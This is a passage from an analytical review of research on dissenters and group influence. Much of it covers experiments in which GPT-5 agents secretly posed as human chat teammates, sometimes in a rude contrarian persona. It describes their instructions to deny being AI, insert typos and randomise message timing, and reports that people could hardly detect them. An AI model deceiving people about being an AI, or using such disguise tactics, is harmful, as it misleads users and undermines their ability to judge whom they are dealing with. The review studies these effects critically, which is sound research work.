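This experiment used two dissenters, and given the 1976 result, we can't assume that one would have been enough. But some experiments on thinking did use one, including Nemeth's comparisons of sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. Personnaz and Guillon staged discussions of abortion in which one anti-abortion confederate faced three participants who supported abortion, or three such confederates faced one participant. Afterwards they played back the recordings and asked participants what they had been thinking and feeling at each stage.

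When participants faced a lone opponent, their negative thoughts shifted during the discussion from their relationship with the opponent to the arguments. When they faced three opponents, the shift went the other way. Of all these experiments, this one is closest to Bob's situation, because people talked freely about something that mattered to them and one person kept disagreeing.

We should therefore expect a lone human dissenter in a group of three to change few votes, as the sceptic says, but to have a larger effect on what the other two consider. Kevin and Stuart may well release on Friday as planned, but first find and fix a fault on the login page that Bob never mentioned.

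Thinking more broadly helps when there are better answers to find, as there were in the puzzles in Nemeth's research. If Kevin and Stuart have ten minutes to decide and no access to the logs, it may only give them more to worry about.

### How groups treat people who won't give way

Dissent can also make members feel much worse about one another. In 1951 Stanley Schachter studied how groups respond to a member who keeps disagreeing. Butera and colleagues explain that the others at first direct more of their messages to the dissenter, mainly to restore agreement. If that fails, they may reject the dissenter altogether. Latane and Wolf, who also cite a replication by Emerson, note that rejection is more likely in close-knit groups and see it as a way of removing the source of the pressure.

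Bob's influence is hard to judge from chat logs. A burst of replies to Bob could mean that Kevin and Stuart are taking his objection seriously or trying to get him to drop it. Silence afterwards could mean that he has persuaded them or that they have stopped reading.

In a group of three, the other two can easily reject a dissenter. Kevin and Stuart need only open another chat without Bob. According to Butera and colleagues, consistent dissenters have less influence in cohesive groups, especially when the group can easily get rid of them. Moscovici claimed nearly the opposite in his lecture, that a deviant's chances improve as the pressure to conform increases, though he added that this still needed confirmation. Both claims may hold if a close group has to listen to a dissenter it can't remove. An AI that the company has assigned to the team for a year might be such a dissenter, unlike one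 that joins a single chat.

Even without rejection, a stubborn dissenter can push people away from the position he defends. Butera and colleagues mention a few studies in which this happened when the minority was rigid and came across as dogmatic. A human who notices the mood turning against him can soften his tone, but an AI instructed to challenge every suggestion may carry on as before. Stuart, who was privately inclined to wait, may then end up wanting Friday more than he did at the start.

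People also see some good in dissenters. The students in the 1969 experiment rated the confederates as less competent than the other participants, but they thought the confederate who spoke first was more sure of her answers than the second, whom they saw as a follower. Moscovici noted more generally that deviants win little sympathy but a good deal of admiration. A questionnaire that measures only how much Stuart likes Bob could miss any admiration Stuart has for him.

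The admiration can also affect what people do later. Nemeth and Chiles found that people who had earlier heard a consistent minority were braver about contradicting a majority themselves. Bob's objection on Friday might therefore make it easier for Stuart to object next month, when Bob is not there. But if Stuart has watched Kevin lose patience with Bob and shut him out of the discussion, he could just as well conclude that objecting is a bad idea. Schachter's result is a reason to worry about this second outcome. Which one occurs may depend more on how Kevin reacts than on what Bob does.

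## What undisclosed AI members did in groups of three

Based on the human experiments, a lone dissenter should change few votes, make the others think harder and lose some of their goodwill. Yan and colleagues gave undisclosed AI members this role. The contrarian AIs made some groups less comfortable, and in one task people improved more after chatting with a contrarian AI. But the main figures for harm to the group come from only one of the three tasks, and nobody measured whether participants moved towards the AI's position.

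### The ten-minute chats

Yan and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. After exclusions, they had 905 participants in 572 groups. Most had jobs, and about four in five lived in Europe or Africa. Each participant did a task alone, discussed it by text for ten minutes, then did it alone again.

The analytical task was a survival exercise in which participants ranked twelve items by how useful they would be after a plane crash in deep snow. Each list's error can be measured against an expert ranking, which puts a cigarette lighter without fluid first, because its spark can start a fire, and the compass and map last. In the ethical task, participants decided whether a self-driving car should kill its passenger, kill ten pedestrians or choose at random. In the creative task, they invented the plot of a film about artificial general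 intelligence, an AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

Two of the three tasks were therefore about AI, which could have made participants wonder whether a teammate was an AI, but detection did not differ significantly between tasks.

The AIs had instructions for passing as people. They had to write no more than 20 words at a time, skip some capital letters, make small spelling mistakes, correct themselves now and then and mention everyday experiences. If anyone asked whether they were AIs, they had to deny it.

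The timing of their messages could also have revealed that they were AIs. Five researchers tried versions that took turns, wrote at fixed intervals or replied whenever somebody else wrote, and chose one that relied on chance. Each AI checked the chat about every 25 seconds, give or take six, and had a 50 per cent chance of writing something each time. That works out at roughly one message every 50 seconds, or 12 in a chat. If two AIs tried to write at once, the program delayed one by ten seconds. No AI could send more than three messages in a row, so these AIs had less scope to dominate the chat than the talkative Clever Lamarr.

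In a pilot, 15 people each chatted with two of these AIs and rated how human they seemed. The average rating was 5.43 out of 7.

### Four papers, probably one experiment

Three companion papers appear to describe the same chats. If they analysed the same people, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between separate experiments would be.

The overlap is nearly certain for one of the three. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, studied how people judged who was an AI. Both this and the main paper report 887 judgements of human teammates, of which 245 were "AI", 495 "human" and 147 "not sure". The main paper has usable judgements from 871 people in 556 groups, and the later one has them from 786 people in 471 groups, which is 85 fewer of each. Dropping the groups with one supportive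 and one contrarian AI would produce this difference, since each had only one human, and the later paper doesn't include that type of group.

The other two papers each cover one task. Jin, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Join the Moral Circle*, analysed 217 people discussing the self-driving car. *Emergent Learner Agency in Implicit Human-AI Collaboration* covers 224 people inventing a film plot. Both papers identify the model behind the AIs as GPT-5 and report the same pilot of 15 people, with the same average rating. Their all-human groups contain 93 and 90 people, as in the main experiment. The share of AIs that participants detected also matches the main paper's figures for the same tasks and personas, to within rounding.

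However, the numbers of participants in the groups with an AI differ by a few people, perhaps because the papers excluded participants by different rules. Both papers also call their participants university students, but only 61 of the 905 people in the main experiment gave "student" as their employment status. If these are the same people, at least one description is wrong. It is still safest to treat the four papers as one experiment analysed in four ways.

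### What gave the AIs away, and what people looked at

Participants labelled AI and human teammates as AI almost equally often (30.8 and 27.6 per cent). They labelled 52.4 per cent of the AIs and 55.8 per cent of the humans as human, and were unsure about the rest.

In the 2026 paper, Yan and colleagues also calculated d′, a standard measure of how well people can tell two kinds of thing apart, where zero means they can't do it at all. It was 0.117 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.007 to 0.257). In teams of two humans and one AI (2H+1AI), it was 0.017 for contrarian AIs and −0.068 for supportive ones, so a bad-tempered manner did not help people recognise the AI. People who knew more about AI did not do significantly better.

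But the AIs wrote differently from people. In 149 teams of two humans and one AI, a statistical model based on features of the messages identified the AI 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with a third for random guessing. The AIs used fewer function words such as "the" and "of", a wider vocabulary and a more positive tone.

They also had a more conversational style, which participants took as a sign that a teammate was human. Participants were more likely to suspect teammates who replied quickly, but speed did not reliably distinguish AIs from humans in these teams. Across all the groups, the AIs tended to reply more slowly. People who suspected a teammate often mentioned speed, repetition or a scripted manner in their written explanations.

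The first view, that a hidden AI acts like a confederate, depends on Bob typing roughly what a person would type. These results show that teammates can take Bob for a person even when Bob's messages are unlike a person's. So if an undetected AI had more or less influence than a human confederate, the reason might be unusual writing that nobody consciously noticed.

People may still have had a faint sense that their AI teammates were different, which a yes-or-no question about identity can miss. They rated AI teammates as slightly less human than human ones (5.10 against 5.40) and trusted them slightly less (5.22 against 5.47).

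### A detection score that depends on the group

To find out whether detection changed the AIs' effects, Yan and colleagues gave each participant a score, the Balanced Detection Index:

D = (A + 0.5) / (N_AI + 1) + (H + 0.5) / (N_H + 1) − 1

A is the number of AI teammates the participant correctly called AI, and N_AI is the number of AI teammates. H and N_H are the corresponding counts for human teammates. Adding the halves and ones (smoothing) avoids division by zero when a participant's teammates are all AI or all human.

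Suppose Kevin and Stuart are human and Bob is an AI. Kevin has one teammate of each kind, so both denominators are 2. If he labels both correctly, his score is 1.5/2 + 1.5/2 − 1 = 0.5. One correct label gives 1.5/2 + 0.5/2 − 1 = 0, and none gives −0.5. Yan and colleagues describe the index as running from −1 to 1, but nobody in their experiment could score more than 0.5.

In the other types of group, the maximum is even lower. A participant who correctly labels two human teammates scores 0.5/1 + 2.5/3 − 1 = 0.33, and so does one who correctly labels two AIs. The same answers therefore produce different scores in different groups.

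| The participant's answers | Three humans (3H) | Two humans, one AI (2H+1AI) | One human, two AIs (1H+2AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| "Human" for both | 0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| "AI" for both | −0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| "Not sure" for both | −0.33 | −0.50 | −0.33 |

A participant who assumes everyone is human scores as an excellent detector in a group of three humans and a terrible one in a group with two AIs. In both groups, the participant has only one kind of teammate to judge, so the score measures how readily they say "human" or "AI", not how well they can tell the two apart. The index also counts "not sure" as a mistake, so a participant who gives that answer for both teammates scores as badly as one who confidently misjudges both.

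The appendices mislabel the index as a measure of baseline depression, possibly because BDI is also the usual abbreviation for the Beck Depression Inventory, a psychological questionnaire. The sample sizes and formulas show that the analyses used the detection index.

### Effects on the group and on individual answers

After the chat, participants answered seven questions about psychological safety, such as whether it was safe to take a risk in the team, and rated their satisfaction with the teamwork. Two trained raters, who did not know which groups contained AIs, scored the chats from 1 to 5 on how well members shared ideas, engaged with each other and made progress.

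The paper's main results are differences between groups containing AIs and all-human groups, measured in standard deviations. The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons, because enough comparisons will produce some differences by chance.

In groups with one contrarian AI, psychological safety was 0.67 lower (adjusted p = 0.003) and discussion quality was 0.86 lower (p = 0.001). In groups with one supportive AI, discussion quality was 0.59 higher (p = 0.012), but safety did not change significantly. Two contrarian AIs lowered safety by 0.88, a barely significant difference (p = 0.049). Satisfaction did not differ significantly for any type of group.

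Individual performance improved in only one of the three tasks, the survival exercise. People who had chatted with another human and a contrarian AI improved their rankings by a reported 0.88 standard deviations more than people in all-human groups (p = 0.012).

Yan and colleagues conclude that contrarian personas "consistently undermined psychological safety and discussion quality" in mixed teams. Their appendices don't support the word "consistently". The statistical model allows each AI's effect to differ between tasks, so its basic coefficients describe only the reference task, which was the creative one. The effects for the other tasks can be calculated from the averages in the appendices.

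| Difference from all-human groups, in standard deviations | Creative | Ethical | Analytical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.07 | −0.31 |
| Safety, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| Safety, one supportive AI | +0.15 | +0.35 | 0.00 |
| Discussion quality, one contrarian AI | −0.86 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| Discussion quality, one supportive AI | +0.59 | +0.66 | +0.73 |
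| Individual gain, one contrarian AI | −0.03 | −0.02 | +0.85 |
| Individual gain, one supportive AI | +0.34 | +0.13 | +0.39 |

A single contrarian AI clearly did harm only when people were inventing a film plot. In the ethical task, it made almost no difference to safety. A simple average over the three tasks gives a drop of about 0.35 in safety, roughly half the headline figure, and 0.34 in quality, roughly two fifths of the headline figure. The effect may still be similar across tasks, since the differences between them were not significant after adjustment either. But the headline safety figure of −0.67 is the worst of the three task results, not the effect of a contrarian AI on teams in general.

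The benefit of a supportive AI for discussion quality is more dependable, because it is about the same size in every task. Some loss of safety also appears in every task with two contrarian AIs, though participants in those groups had no human teammate.

The figure of 0.88 for individual performance is how much larger the contrarian AI's effect was in the survival exercise than in the creative task. The effect in the survival exercise alone was 0.85, and it remained significant after adjustment (p < 0.001).

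Dissent may not have caused that large improvement. People with two supportive AIs also improved significantly more than those in all-human groups, by 0.62 (p = 0.029), and all five types of group with an AI had higher averages than the all-human ones. The contrarian AI did better than the supportive one by 0.46, but the difference was not significant after adjustment (p = 0.126). The survival exercise has been in print since at least 1987, so GPT-5's training data probably included the expert ranking, which puts the lighter at the top, or discussions of it. An AI could use that information to help people whether it was friendly or rude.

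Scepticism could also help on its own in a task where the obvious answers are often wrong. Suppose Stuart puts the compass near the top because lost people need directions. If Bob writes only "really? not convinced", Stuart may realise that a compass is of little use to someone who doesn't know where the nearest town is. If Stuart had already ranked the items correctly, the same message could have made his list worse.

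Yan and colleagues removed 67 people for writing too little in the chat, which may hide some of the harm. Some of them may have gone quiet because a teammate kept dismissing their ideas. If contrarian AIs silenced more people than other teammates did, the exclusions removed some of the people those AIs affected most. The paper does not report how many people were removed from each type of group.

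### Disagreement or rudeness

Besides having the AI disagree, the contrarian persona's instructions told it to be blunt, abrupt and mildly dismissive, and sometimes to sound annoyed or indifferent. Yan and colleagues nevertheless describe both personas as constructive. A person who used this tone would also make a team less comfortable, even while agreeing with everybody.

The researchers tried to find out how much of the effect came from the AIs' choice of words. They counted nine features of the AIs' language, such as positive emotion, politeness and conflict. They then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the difference between the contrarian and supportive personas these features accounted for. The analysis left out the all-human groups.

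The personas' language clearly differed. Supportive AIs expressed more positive emotion than human participants did, and contrarian AIs used more negative and moralising words. But for psychological safety, the nine features together accounted for only −0.09 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance, and left −0.56 unexplained. For discussion quality, they accounted for −0.25 (p = 0.054) and left −0.89 unexplained. The clearest single path was that contrarian AIs expressed less positive emotion, which was associated with poorer discussions.

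Yan and colleagues suggest that the unexplained effect on safety was mostly "non-linguistic", possibly caused by response timing and turn-taking. This is hard to accept because participants saw only the AI's messages and when they arrived, and both personas followed the same timing rules. The effect more likely came from aspects of the messages that counting words can't capture. For example, if Stuart suggests an ending for the film and Bob replies "idc", Bob has snubbed him using hardly any emotional vocabulary.

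The discussion-quality scores are also weak because they apparently include the AI's messages, since the raters scored whole chats without knowing who was an AI. The rating guidelines gave the lowest mark for engagement to chats in which members ignored or dismissed ideas, and the contrarian AI was instructed to dismiss suggestions. A supportive AI that asked questions and combined ideas could raise the score without changing how either human behaved. In some groups, two of the three members being scored were AIs.

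The same doubt applies to some of the companion results. In *Emergent Learner Agency*, two coders sorted 2,879 messages about the film plot by what each one did, such as proposing an idea or challenging one. Groups with a contrarian AI challenged ideas more, but the AI wrote most of the challenges, so this gives little reason to think it made its teammates more critical. Only 57 of the messages combined different people's ideas into one proposal, fewer than one per chat.

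Jin and colleagues looked at how people argued about the self-driving car. In groups with a supportive AI, 86 per cent of claims came with a reason or a qualification, compared with 76 per cent in all-human groups (p = 0.028) and 77 per cent in groups with a contrarian AI. This fits the higher quality scores for supportive AIs in the main paper, although both analyses probably use the same chats. The AI's own reasoned claims may have raised the average, because Jin and colleagues don't report limiting this measure to messages from humans, as they did when counting moral vocabulary.

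Groups with either kind of AI also shifted between moral themes less than all-human groups did. An AI that returns to the task about every 50 seconds could produce this result almost by itself.

The results for psychological safety and individual performance are better evidence of an effect on people, because only humans filled in the questionnaires and redid the tasks.

### Does influence depend on awareness?

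Yan and colleagues use the term "social blindspot" for their claim that their AIs influenced people largely regardless of whether those people recognised them as AIs. This is partly right, because an AI can affect someone who doesn't recognise it. In the creative task, participants identified just under a third of the single contrarian AIs. If only the people who recognised the AI had felt less safe, their scores would have had to fall by more than two standard deviations to lower the group average by 0.67. It is much more likely that people who took the AI for human, or weren't sure, felt less safe too.

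Recognising the AI may still make a difference. To test this, Yan and colleagues first added the detection index to their statistical model. The main effects of a single AI hardly changed, but the drop in safety with two contrarian AIs was no longer significant (−0.81, p = 0.121). The index means different things in different groups, so adjusting for it does not hold awareness constant.

They then tested whether the AIs' effects varied with the index. They found no sign of this for discussion quality or individual performance, but the effects on psychological safety (p = 0.003) and satisfaction (p < 0.001) did vary with it. This casts some doubt on the claim that influence is independent of awareness.

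This second test doesn't show that awareness matters either. It combines 17 terms that let the link between the index and the outcome vary by task, type of group or both. A significant result shows that the link varied somewhere, but not where or in which direction.

The index itself could have produced the result. Suppose the only effect is that people feel safer with teammates they believe are human. High scorers in all-human groups would feel safer than low scorers, because they believe both teammates are human, while high scorers in groups with two AIs would feel less safe than low scorers, because they believe both are AIs. The link between detection and safety would then depend on the type of group, even if recognising an AI did not change the effect of its behaviour.

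The follow-up comparisons should have shown whether people who recognised the AI felt its effects more or less strongly, but the published figures can't be right. The reported difference in satisfaction between teams with a supportive AI and teams with a contrarian one is 43.08 points. The questionnaire has ten items scored from 1 to 5, so two people's scores can differ by at most 40. The same figure appears for all three tasks and for both good and poor detectors. Similarly, the safety table repeats 38.80 throughout, and the discussion quality table repeats 3.52. These look like average scores printed in place of differences, so the paper can't be used to answer the question until corrected figures appear.

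The 2026 paper by Yan and colleagues shows that people noticed a good deal, although the word "blindspot" suggests more strongly that they don't notice what the AI is doing to them. The questionnaires did not test that claim, but participants rated contrarian AIs as much more conflictual than supportive ones (4.25 against 2.51 on a seven-point scale) and trusted them less (4.87 against 5.57). Lower psychological safety is also something participants reported. A person who answers that the team rejects people for being different has noticed that something was wrong, even though they don't know that a program was responsible.

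People can judge a teammate's behavior correctly without realizing that the teammate is an AI. If Bob, an undisclosed AI, makes a team unpleasant, Kevin and Stuart may conclude that a colleague dislikes them, and neither will think of asking the company to change Bob's settings.

The experiment also can't show that the effects had anything to do with AI, because no human followed the contrarian persona's instructions for comparison, and no group knew it had an AI member.

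### How the results compare with those for human dissenters

The loss of psychological safety fits research on people, which shows that groups often turn against a member who won't give way. Teammates also trusted the contrarian AIs less than the supportive ones. But the human dissenters in that research defended a position, usually without insults, so the AIs' rudeness could explain the loss even if their disagreement did no harm.

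The contrarian AI's effects on thinking only partly match Nemeth's findings. The improvement in the survival exercise resembles her finding that dissent helps people find correct answers they had missed. But her sincere dissenters also made people more creative, and the contrarian AI did not, even though most participants did not recognise it as an AI. Human raters found no improvement in the film plots that people wrote afterwards, and neither did *Emergent Learner Agency*, which used a program to measure how widely each plot's ideas ranged.

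One likely reason is that Nemeth's dissenters gave arguments. The contrarian AI had at most 20 words per message, held no fixed position, and could dismiss an idea without offering another. Moscovici's minorities gave people a definite alternative to consider, such as the possibility that the slide was green, while Bob's teammates learned only that Bob often objected. The experiment is therefore a better test of a colleague who objects to everything than of a minority with its own view.

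The groups with two AIs weren't a new version of Asch's experiment, since the AIs had no wrong answer to agree on.

Jin and colleagues came closest to measuring persuasion in their paper on the self-driving car. Of the 205 participants who answered both before and after the chat, 20.5 per cent changed their answer. After adjustment for first answers and other differences, the estimated chance of changing was 30 per cent with a contrarian AI, 21 per cent with a supportive one and 17 per cent in all-human groups. None of these differences was significant. People's first choices mattered more, since those who had chosen to let the car decide at random were the most likely to switch.

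The gap of 13 percentage points between contrarian and all-human groups is close to the upper end of what the human experiments suggest a lone dissenter can achieve, which is to sway about 15 per cent of the people he disagrees with. But the estimate is so uncertain that the true gap could be zero or much larger. People who changed their answer also didn't necessarily move towards the AI's view. Someone who switched from sparing the passenger to sparing the pedestrians may have done so because of the other human, or despite what the AI wrote.

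Existing data from the survival exercise could provide a better answer. Yan and colleagues have each participant's ranking from before and after the chat, and the logs show what the AI wrote about each item. If Bob argued that the compass was useless, a researcher could check whether Kevin and Stuart moved it down their lists, and whether they did so more than people in all-human groups. The published analysis reports only how close participants' final lists came to the experts' list.

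## Whether knowing that a member is an AI changes its influence

Yan and colleagues never told participants which teammates were AIs, so their chats can't show how Bob's influence would change if Kevin and Stuart knew. On the first view, Bob should keep most of that influence because Kevin and Stuart would still respond out of social habit. On the second, Bob could lose a good deal of influence, or gain some on questions where Stuart trusts a machine more than a colleague. To test this, an experimenter has to keep a member's behaviour the same and change only whether people believe the member is an AI.

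### One player, two labels

The cleanest test so far is *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026), in which 236 people played a public goods game online. Each group had three people and a simple computer program. About half of the participants read that the fourth player was an AI. The others read that it was human, so for them the program was an undisclosed artificial member.

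In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared account. The experimenters multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 150 tokens. But a player who keeps all 100 while the other three contribute everything ends with 212.5. Each contributed token returns only 0.375 tokens to the player who gave it, so a player always earns more by keeping tokens, even though the group earns the most when everyone contributes everything.

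The program always contributed all its tokens, always contributed none, or matched the group's average from the previous round. Participants did not know which strategy it used.

Mutzner and colleagues expected people to contribute less, and to be less influenced by the group, when they thought the fourth player was an AI. They also expected a generous program to raise contributions, a selfish one to erode them and a matching one to keep them at an intermediate level. They predicted that people who thought their group was all human would be more likely to carry their cooperative habits into a later game.

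The label made almost no difference. Contributions began at around 40 to 50 tokens and declined to around 30 to 40, as they usually do in such games. People in groups with a labelled AI contributed an average of 0.40 tokens less than people in the other groups, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 less to 2.95 more. Participants gave more after rounds in which the others had given more, and this tendency was about equally strong under both labels. Forty-four participants said they had doubted the description of their group, but excluding them did not reveal an effect of the label either.

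To see whether cooperation persisted, the experimenters then had each participant play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, supposedly with another member of the same group. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate; both do better if both cooperate than if neither does, but each can gain by betraying the other. The partner was actually a simulation that always cooperated. People who had contributed more in the first game cooperated more in this one, whichever label they had seen. Participants also had similar views of what was acceptable under both labels. They thought that contributing nothing was very inappropriate and that people should contribute slightly more than they did.

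One survey answer did differ, with people in the AI condition agreeing slightly less that they had aligned their behaviour with the group's expectations (p = 0.031). This could be a small loss of normative influence, or it could be chance, since there were several survey questions.

Mutzner and colleagues conclude that any effect of the label on contributions was smaller than five tokens. This is probably too confident, because they treated participants as independent even though members of the same group saw the same totals and responded to one another. There were only about 80 groups, so the true margin of error is likely to be wider. They also added this test, with its five-token limit, after registering their plans for the study.

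### What a group total can hide

After each round, participants saw only their own earnings and the group's total. Someone who saw a total of 160 tokens could not tell whether the AI had contributed 100 of them or none. Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that this may be why the label didn't matter, and limit their conclusion to situations where people can't see who did what.

The result is also hard to apply to Bob because the program's strategy made no reliable difference to what people contributed, even though one version gave everything and another gave nothing. An experiment can't show whether a label reduces a member's influence if the member had no measurable influence to begin with.

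The published regression suggests that the influence was probably small. Participants gave about 0.14 tokens more for every additional token the others had contributed on average in the previous round. A program that gives 100 tokens instead of none raises the average of a participant's three partners by 33 tokens, which should increase the participant's next contribution by only about five.

Comparing average contributions under the two labels could also miss a change in influence. If people ignore the fourth player once they know it is an AI, the generous program stops raising contributions and the selfish one stops lowering them, so the overall average may stay the same. To detect this change, the experimenters would have to compare the gap in contributions between the generous and selfish programs under each label, which their main regression doesn't do.

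The experiment is therefore good evidence that people don't stop cooperating just because one member of their group is an AI, but much weaker evidence about whether they would discount that member's opinion. In a work chat, Bob's name appears beside everything Bob writes, so Stuart can easily take the source into account.

The result may also depend on having other people in the group. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Makovi and colleagues in which people cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines. Someone whose two teammates are both disclosed AIs (1H+2AI) may be closer to that situation than to the one Mutzner and colleagues studied.

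### Counting dots and interpreting pictures

Showing people which answer came from an AI and which from a human had a small but detectable effect. Riva, Aureli and Silvestrini (2022), in *Social influences in the digital era*, invented pairs of answers and attributed one answer in each pair to an AI and the other to a human.

In the first study, 156 people saw between 138 and 288 white dots for seven seconds and then estimated how many there were. Before answering, they saw one estimate from an AI and one from a human. One estimate was always 15 per cent too high and the other 15 per cent too low, and the experimenters varied which source gave the high one. Participants' estimates were closer to the AI's on average, though the effect was small (d = 0.20, a fifth of a standard deviation). Although the two sources were equally inaccurate, 121 participants judged the AI more accurate and 21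 chose the human.

The influence persisted when participants estimated the dots again without help. Those who had seen an AI overestimate raised their original guesses by an average of 35 dots, compared with 16 for those who had seen an AI underestimate.

The second study used dreamlike pictures from the card game Dixit. For each picture, 102 participants saw two plausible interpretations, such as "serenity" and "freedom", one supposedly from an AI and the other from a human. They marked a position between the two on an 11-point scale. This time they leaned towards the human's interpretation, but only by about a quarter of a point from the middle (d = 0.23).

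The second view predicts this pattern. If Kevin and Stuart learn that Bob is an AI, they may trust Bob a little more on how many tests failed and a little less on whether customers will forgive a bug. Whether Friday is too early depends on both questions, so the gain and loss in trust could partly cancel out.

The effects might be smaller still in a conversation. Riva and colleagues showed the two labels side by side, which invites people to compare humans with AIs, whereas someone reading a chat sees one message at a time and may be thinking about the tests. They also ran their study before ChatGPT existed, and people may now think more highly of AI's ability to see what is in a picture.

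People also do not always prefer a human on subjective questions. *Online avatars sway our morals through social influence* describes a virtual reality experiment in which avatars controlled by people and by AI had about the same influence on participants' moral judgements. It is a news report that appears to cover the same research as *Moral conformity in a digital world*.

### When everyone else is a bot

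Several other experiments have put one person in a group where all the other members were disclosed AIs. They show that such a group can still influence people, but they don't show how much more a human group would have influenced them.

*Social Conformity to Bots* (2026) describes a quiz that 72 students played at Heidelberg University in 2022. They answered 23 general-knowledge questions and gave their opinions on six economic policies, then did both again after seeing the answers of three other players. The instructions clearly stated that these players were bots, but the bots had nicknames and computer-generated faces, and their answers each appeared after a short delay.

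On the general-knowledge questions, students scored 63.4 per cent on a conformity index. The index is the share of possible switches to the bots' answer that students made, minus the share of possible switches away from it. On economic policy, they moved 22.9 per cent of the way from their original position to the bots'.

The first figure is much higher than Asch's 36.8 per cent, but the difference doesn't show that bots are more persuasive than people. Asch's participants could see the right answer, whereas many of the students presumably didn't know it. The students also had only ten seconds to respond and earned money for being correct, so copying three players who agreed was often a sensible guess. Those who had done worst on their own copied the most. Some students might also have changed their answers without seeing the bots' answers, and the study had no comparison group to show how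 many.

The shift in political opinions is more surprising, because the bots gave no reasons and the students had nothing to gain by agreeing. For some students, the bots took a more extreme version of the student's own position, while for others they moved towards the opposite side. Both groups followed the bots to a similar extent, which makes the shift harder to explain as a general drift towards moderate answers.

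Afterwards, the experimenters asked the students to describe the "others" in their group, and about 90 per cent did not call them bots. Some students may have forgotten, and some may have thought it too obvious to mention. A few were unsure whether the others were bots, despite the instructions, so disclosure does not guarantee that people will keep in mind what they were told.

### Does it matter how many AIs agree?

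If Kevin knows that two teammates are AIs, he has good reason to treat their agreement as one opinion, since both may run on the same model. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people do this. They had 93 participants discuss violent video games and self-driving cars with one, three or five agents, and told them beforehand that the agents were AIs. The agents took the participant's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other.

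Every condition used the same arguments. A single agent presented all of them, while groups of three or five divided them up. Any difference between the conditions should therefore come from the number of agents, not from how much they said.

When the agents disagreed with participants, three agents moved them an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' position on a six-point scale. With one agent, participants moved 0.16 points away from its position. Five agents had no more effect than three. Participants also reported more social pressure from groups of agents than from a single one. The number of agents made a difference when the topic was video games, but not when it was self-driving cars.

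These results resemble Asch's curve, which also rose between one opponent and three and then levelled off. People evidently don't always treat several disclosed AIs as a single source, even when the additional AIs contribute no new arguments. But Song and colleagues did not test two agents, the number that matters in a triad. They also had no comparison groups in which participants believed the agents were human, so their study can't show whether disclosure weakens the effect of adding more agents.

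### A lone dissenter that everyone knows is an AI

Lee and Lee (2026), in *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives*, included a lone AI dissenter. Each of their 127 participants, recruited in Britain and the United States, had two chats with three agents based on GPT-4o. One was about a factual claim, such as whether koalas belong to the bear family, and the other about a question of values or preference, such as whether customers must always leave a tip in restaurants.

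Participants gave their opinion on a scale from −50 to +50 before the chat and after each of its four rounds. The agents took sides according to the participant's first answer. In the majority condition, all three agents opposed the participant. In the minority condition, one agent opposed the participant throughout and the other two agreed with the participant. The third condition began like the minority condition, but one supporter joined the dissenter in round three and the other in round four.

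The number of agents who disagreed hardly mattered on questions of value. On factual questions, people facing three disagreeing agents ended up further from their first answer than people facing one, by about three quarters of a standard deviation by the last round (g = 0.75, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.22 to 1.28).

This figure, however, counts movement in both directions, so it does not measure persuasion. A participant who became more certain that koalas aren't bears counts as moving as much as one who came to accept the agents' view. Lee and Lee also calculated directional shifts, and the averages for factual questions can be calculated from their published coefficients.

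| Who disagreed with the participant | Average shift towards the opposing view, facts | Switched sides at least once, facts | Switched sides at least once, values |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three agents | 12 points | 46% | 12% |
| One agent | 13 points | 26% | 9% |
| One agent, then two, then three | 3 points | 37% | 9% |

By this measure, a single dissenter moved people as far as a unanimous majority did, but the result isn't reliable. The last two conditions were identical for the first two rounds, when participants in both had one opponent and two supporters, yet the average shift in those rounds was already 12 or 13 points in one condition and close to zero in the other. Because groups that received the same treatment differed this much, we can't determine from this experiment whether one dissenter, such as Bob, is as persuasive as three. None of the differences in direction between the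 conditions was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The percentages for switching sides are also inconclusive. The three figures for factual questions did not differ reliably (p = 0.139), despite the gap between 46 and 26 per cent.

Some participants probably changed their answers because they learned the correct one. The agents opposed participants whether or not the participants were right, so a person who began by calling koalas bears then heard the correct answer from at least one agent. The main analysis doesn't separate these people from those whom an agent talked out of a correct answer, although the two kinds of influence are very different for a team.

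Lee and Lee also asked participants whether they had answered against their true beliefs (compliance) and whether those beliefs had changed (conversion). Moscovici's theory predicts that majorities produce more compliance and minorities more conversion. Neither compliance (p = 0.31) nor conversion (p = 0.72) differed significantly between the conditions. Participants reported more of both on factual questions, and those who were more accepting of AI reported more of both in general.

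This is weak evidence against Moscovici, because he thought people could be converted without noticing it. The participants also had no human teammates to see their answers, so they had less reason than Stuart to hide what they thought. The researchers would have needed to ask about related issues, or test the participants again a few weeks later, to look for conversion. They suggest that the dissenter may have prompted some participants to reflect more deeply, but their evidence is mainly what people wrote afterwards and modest changes during a short session.

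In their written comments, participants found vague or repetitive objections stubborn but took specific ones seriously. One wrote, "They quoted exact years and definitions; that convinced me in the factual task." Lee and Lee (2026) report in *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction*, a companion paper on the same experiment, that some people dismissed the supportive agents as "yes-men" and thought the dissenter was more independent. People who know an agent is an AI can therefore still think it means what it writes, at least compared with agents that seem eager to please.

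The ratings in Lee and Lee's study don't clearly support their description of the dissenter as more trustworthy than the agents in the majority. The high scores in the minority condition are averages over all three agents, two of which agreed with the participant. The dissenter was rated slightly lower than the other two agents, though not significantly. Participants may simply have liked having two agents on their side.

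One comment also suggests that the agents may not have kept to their roles. A participant in the majority condition wrote that all the AIs had "aligned with what I already thought", although all three were supposed to disagree. The participant may have misremembered or changed sides early, but the transcripts are worth checking.

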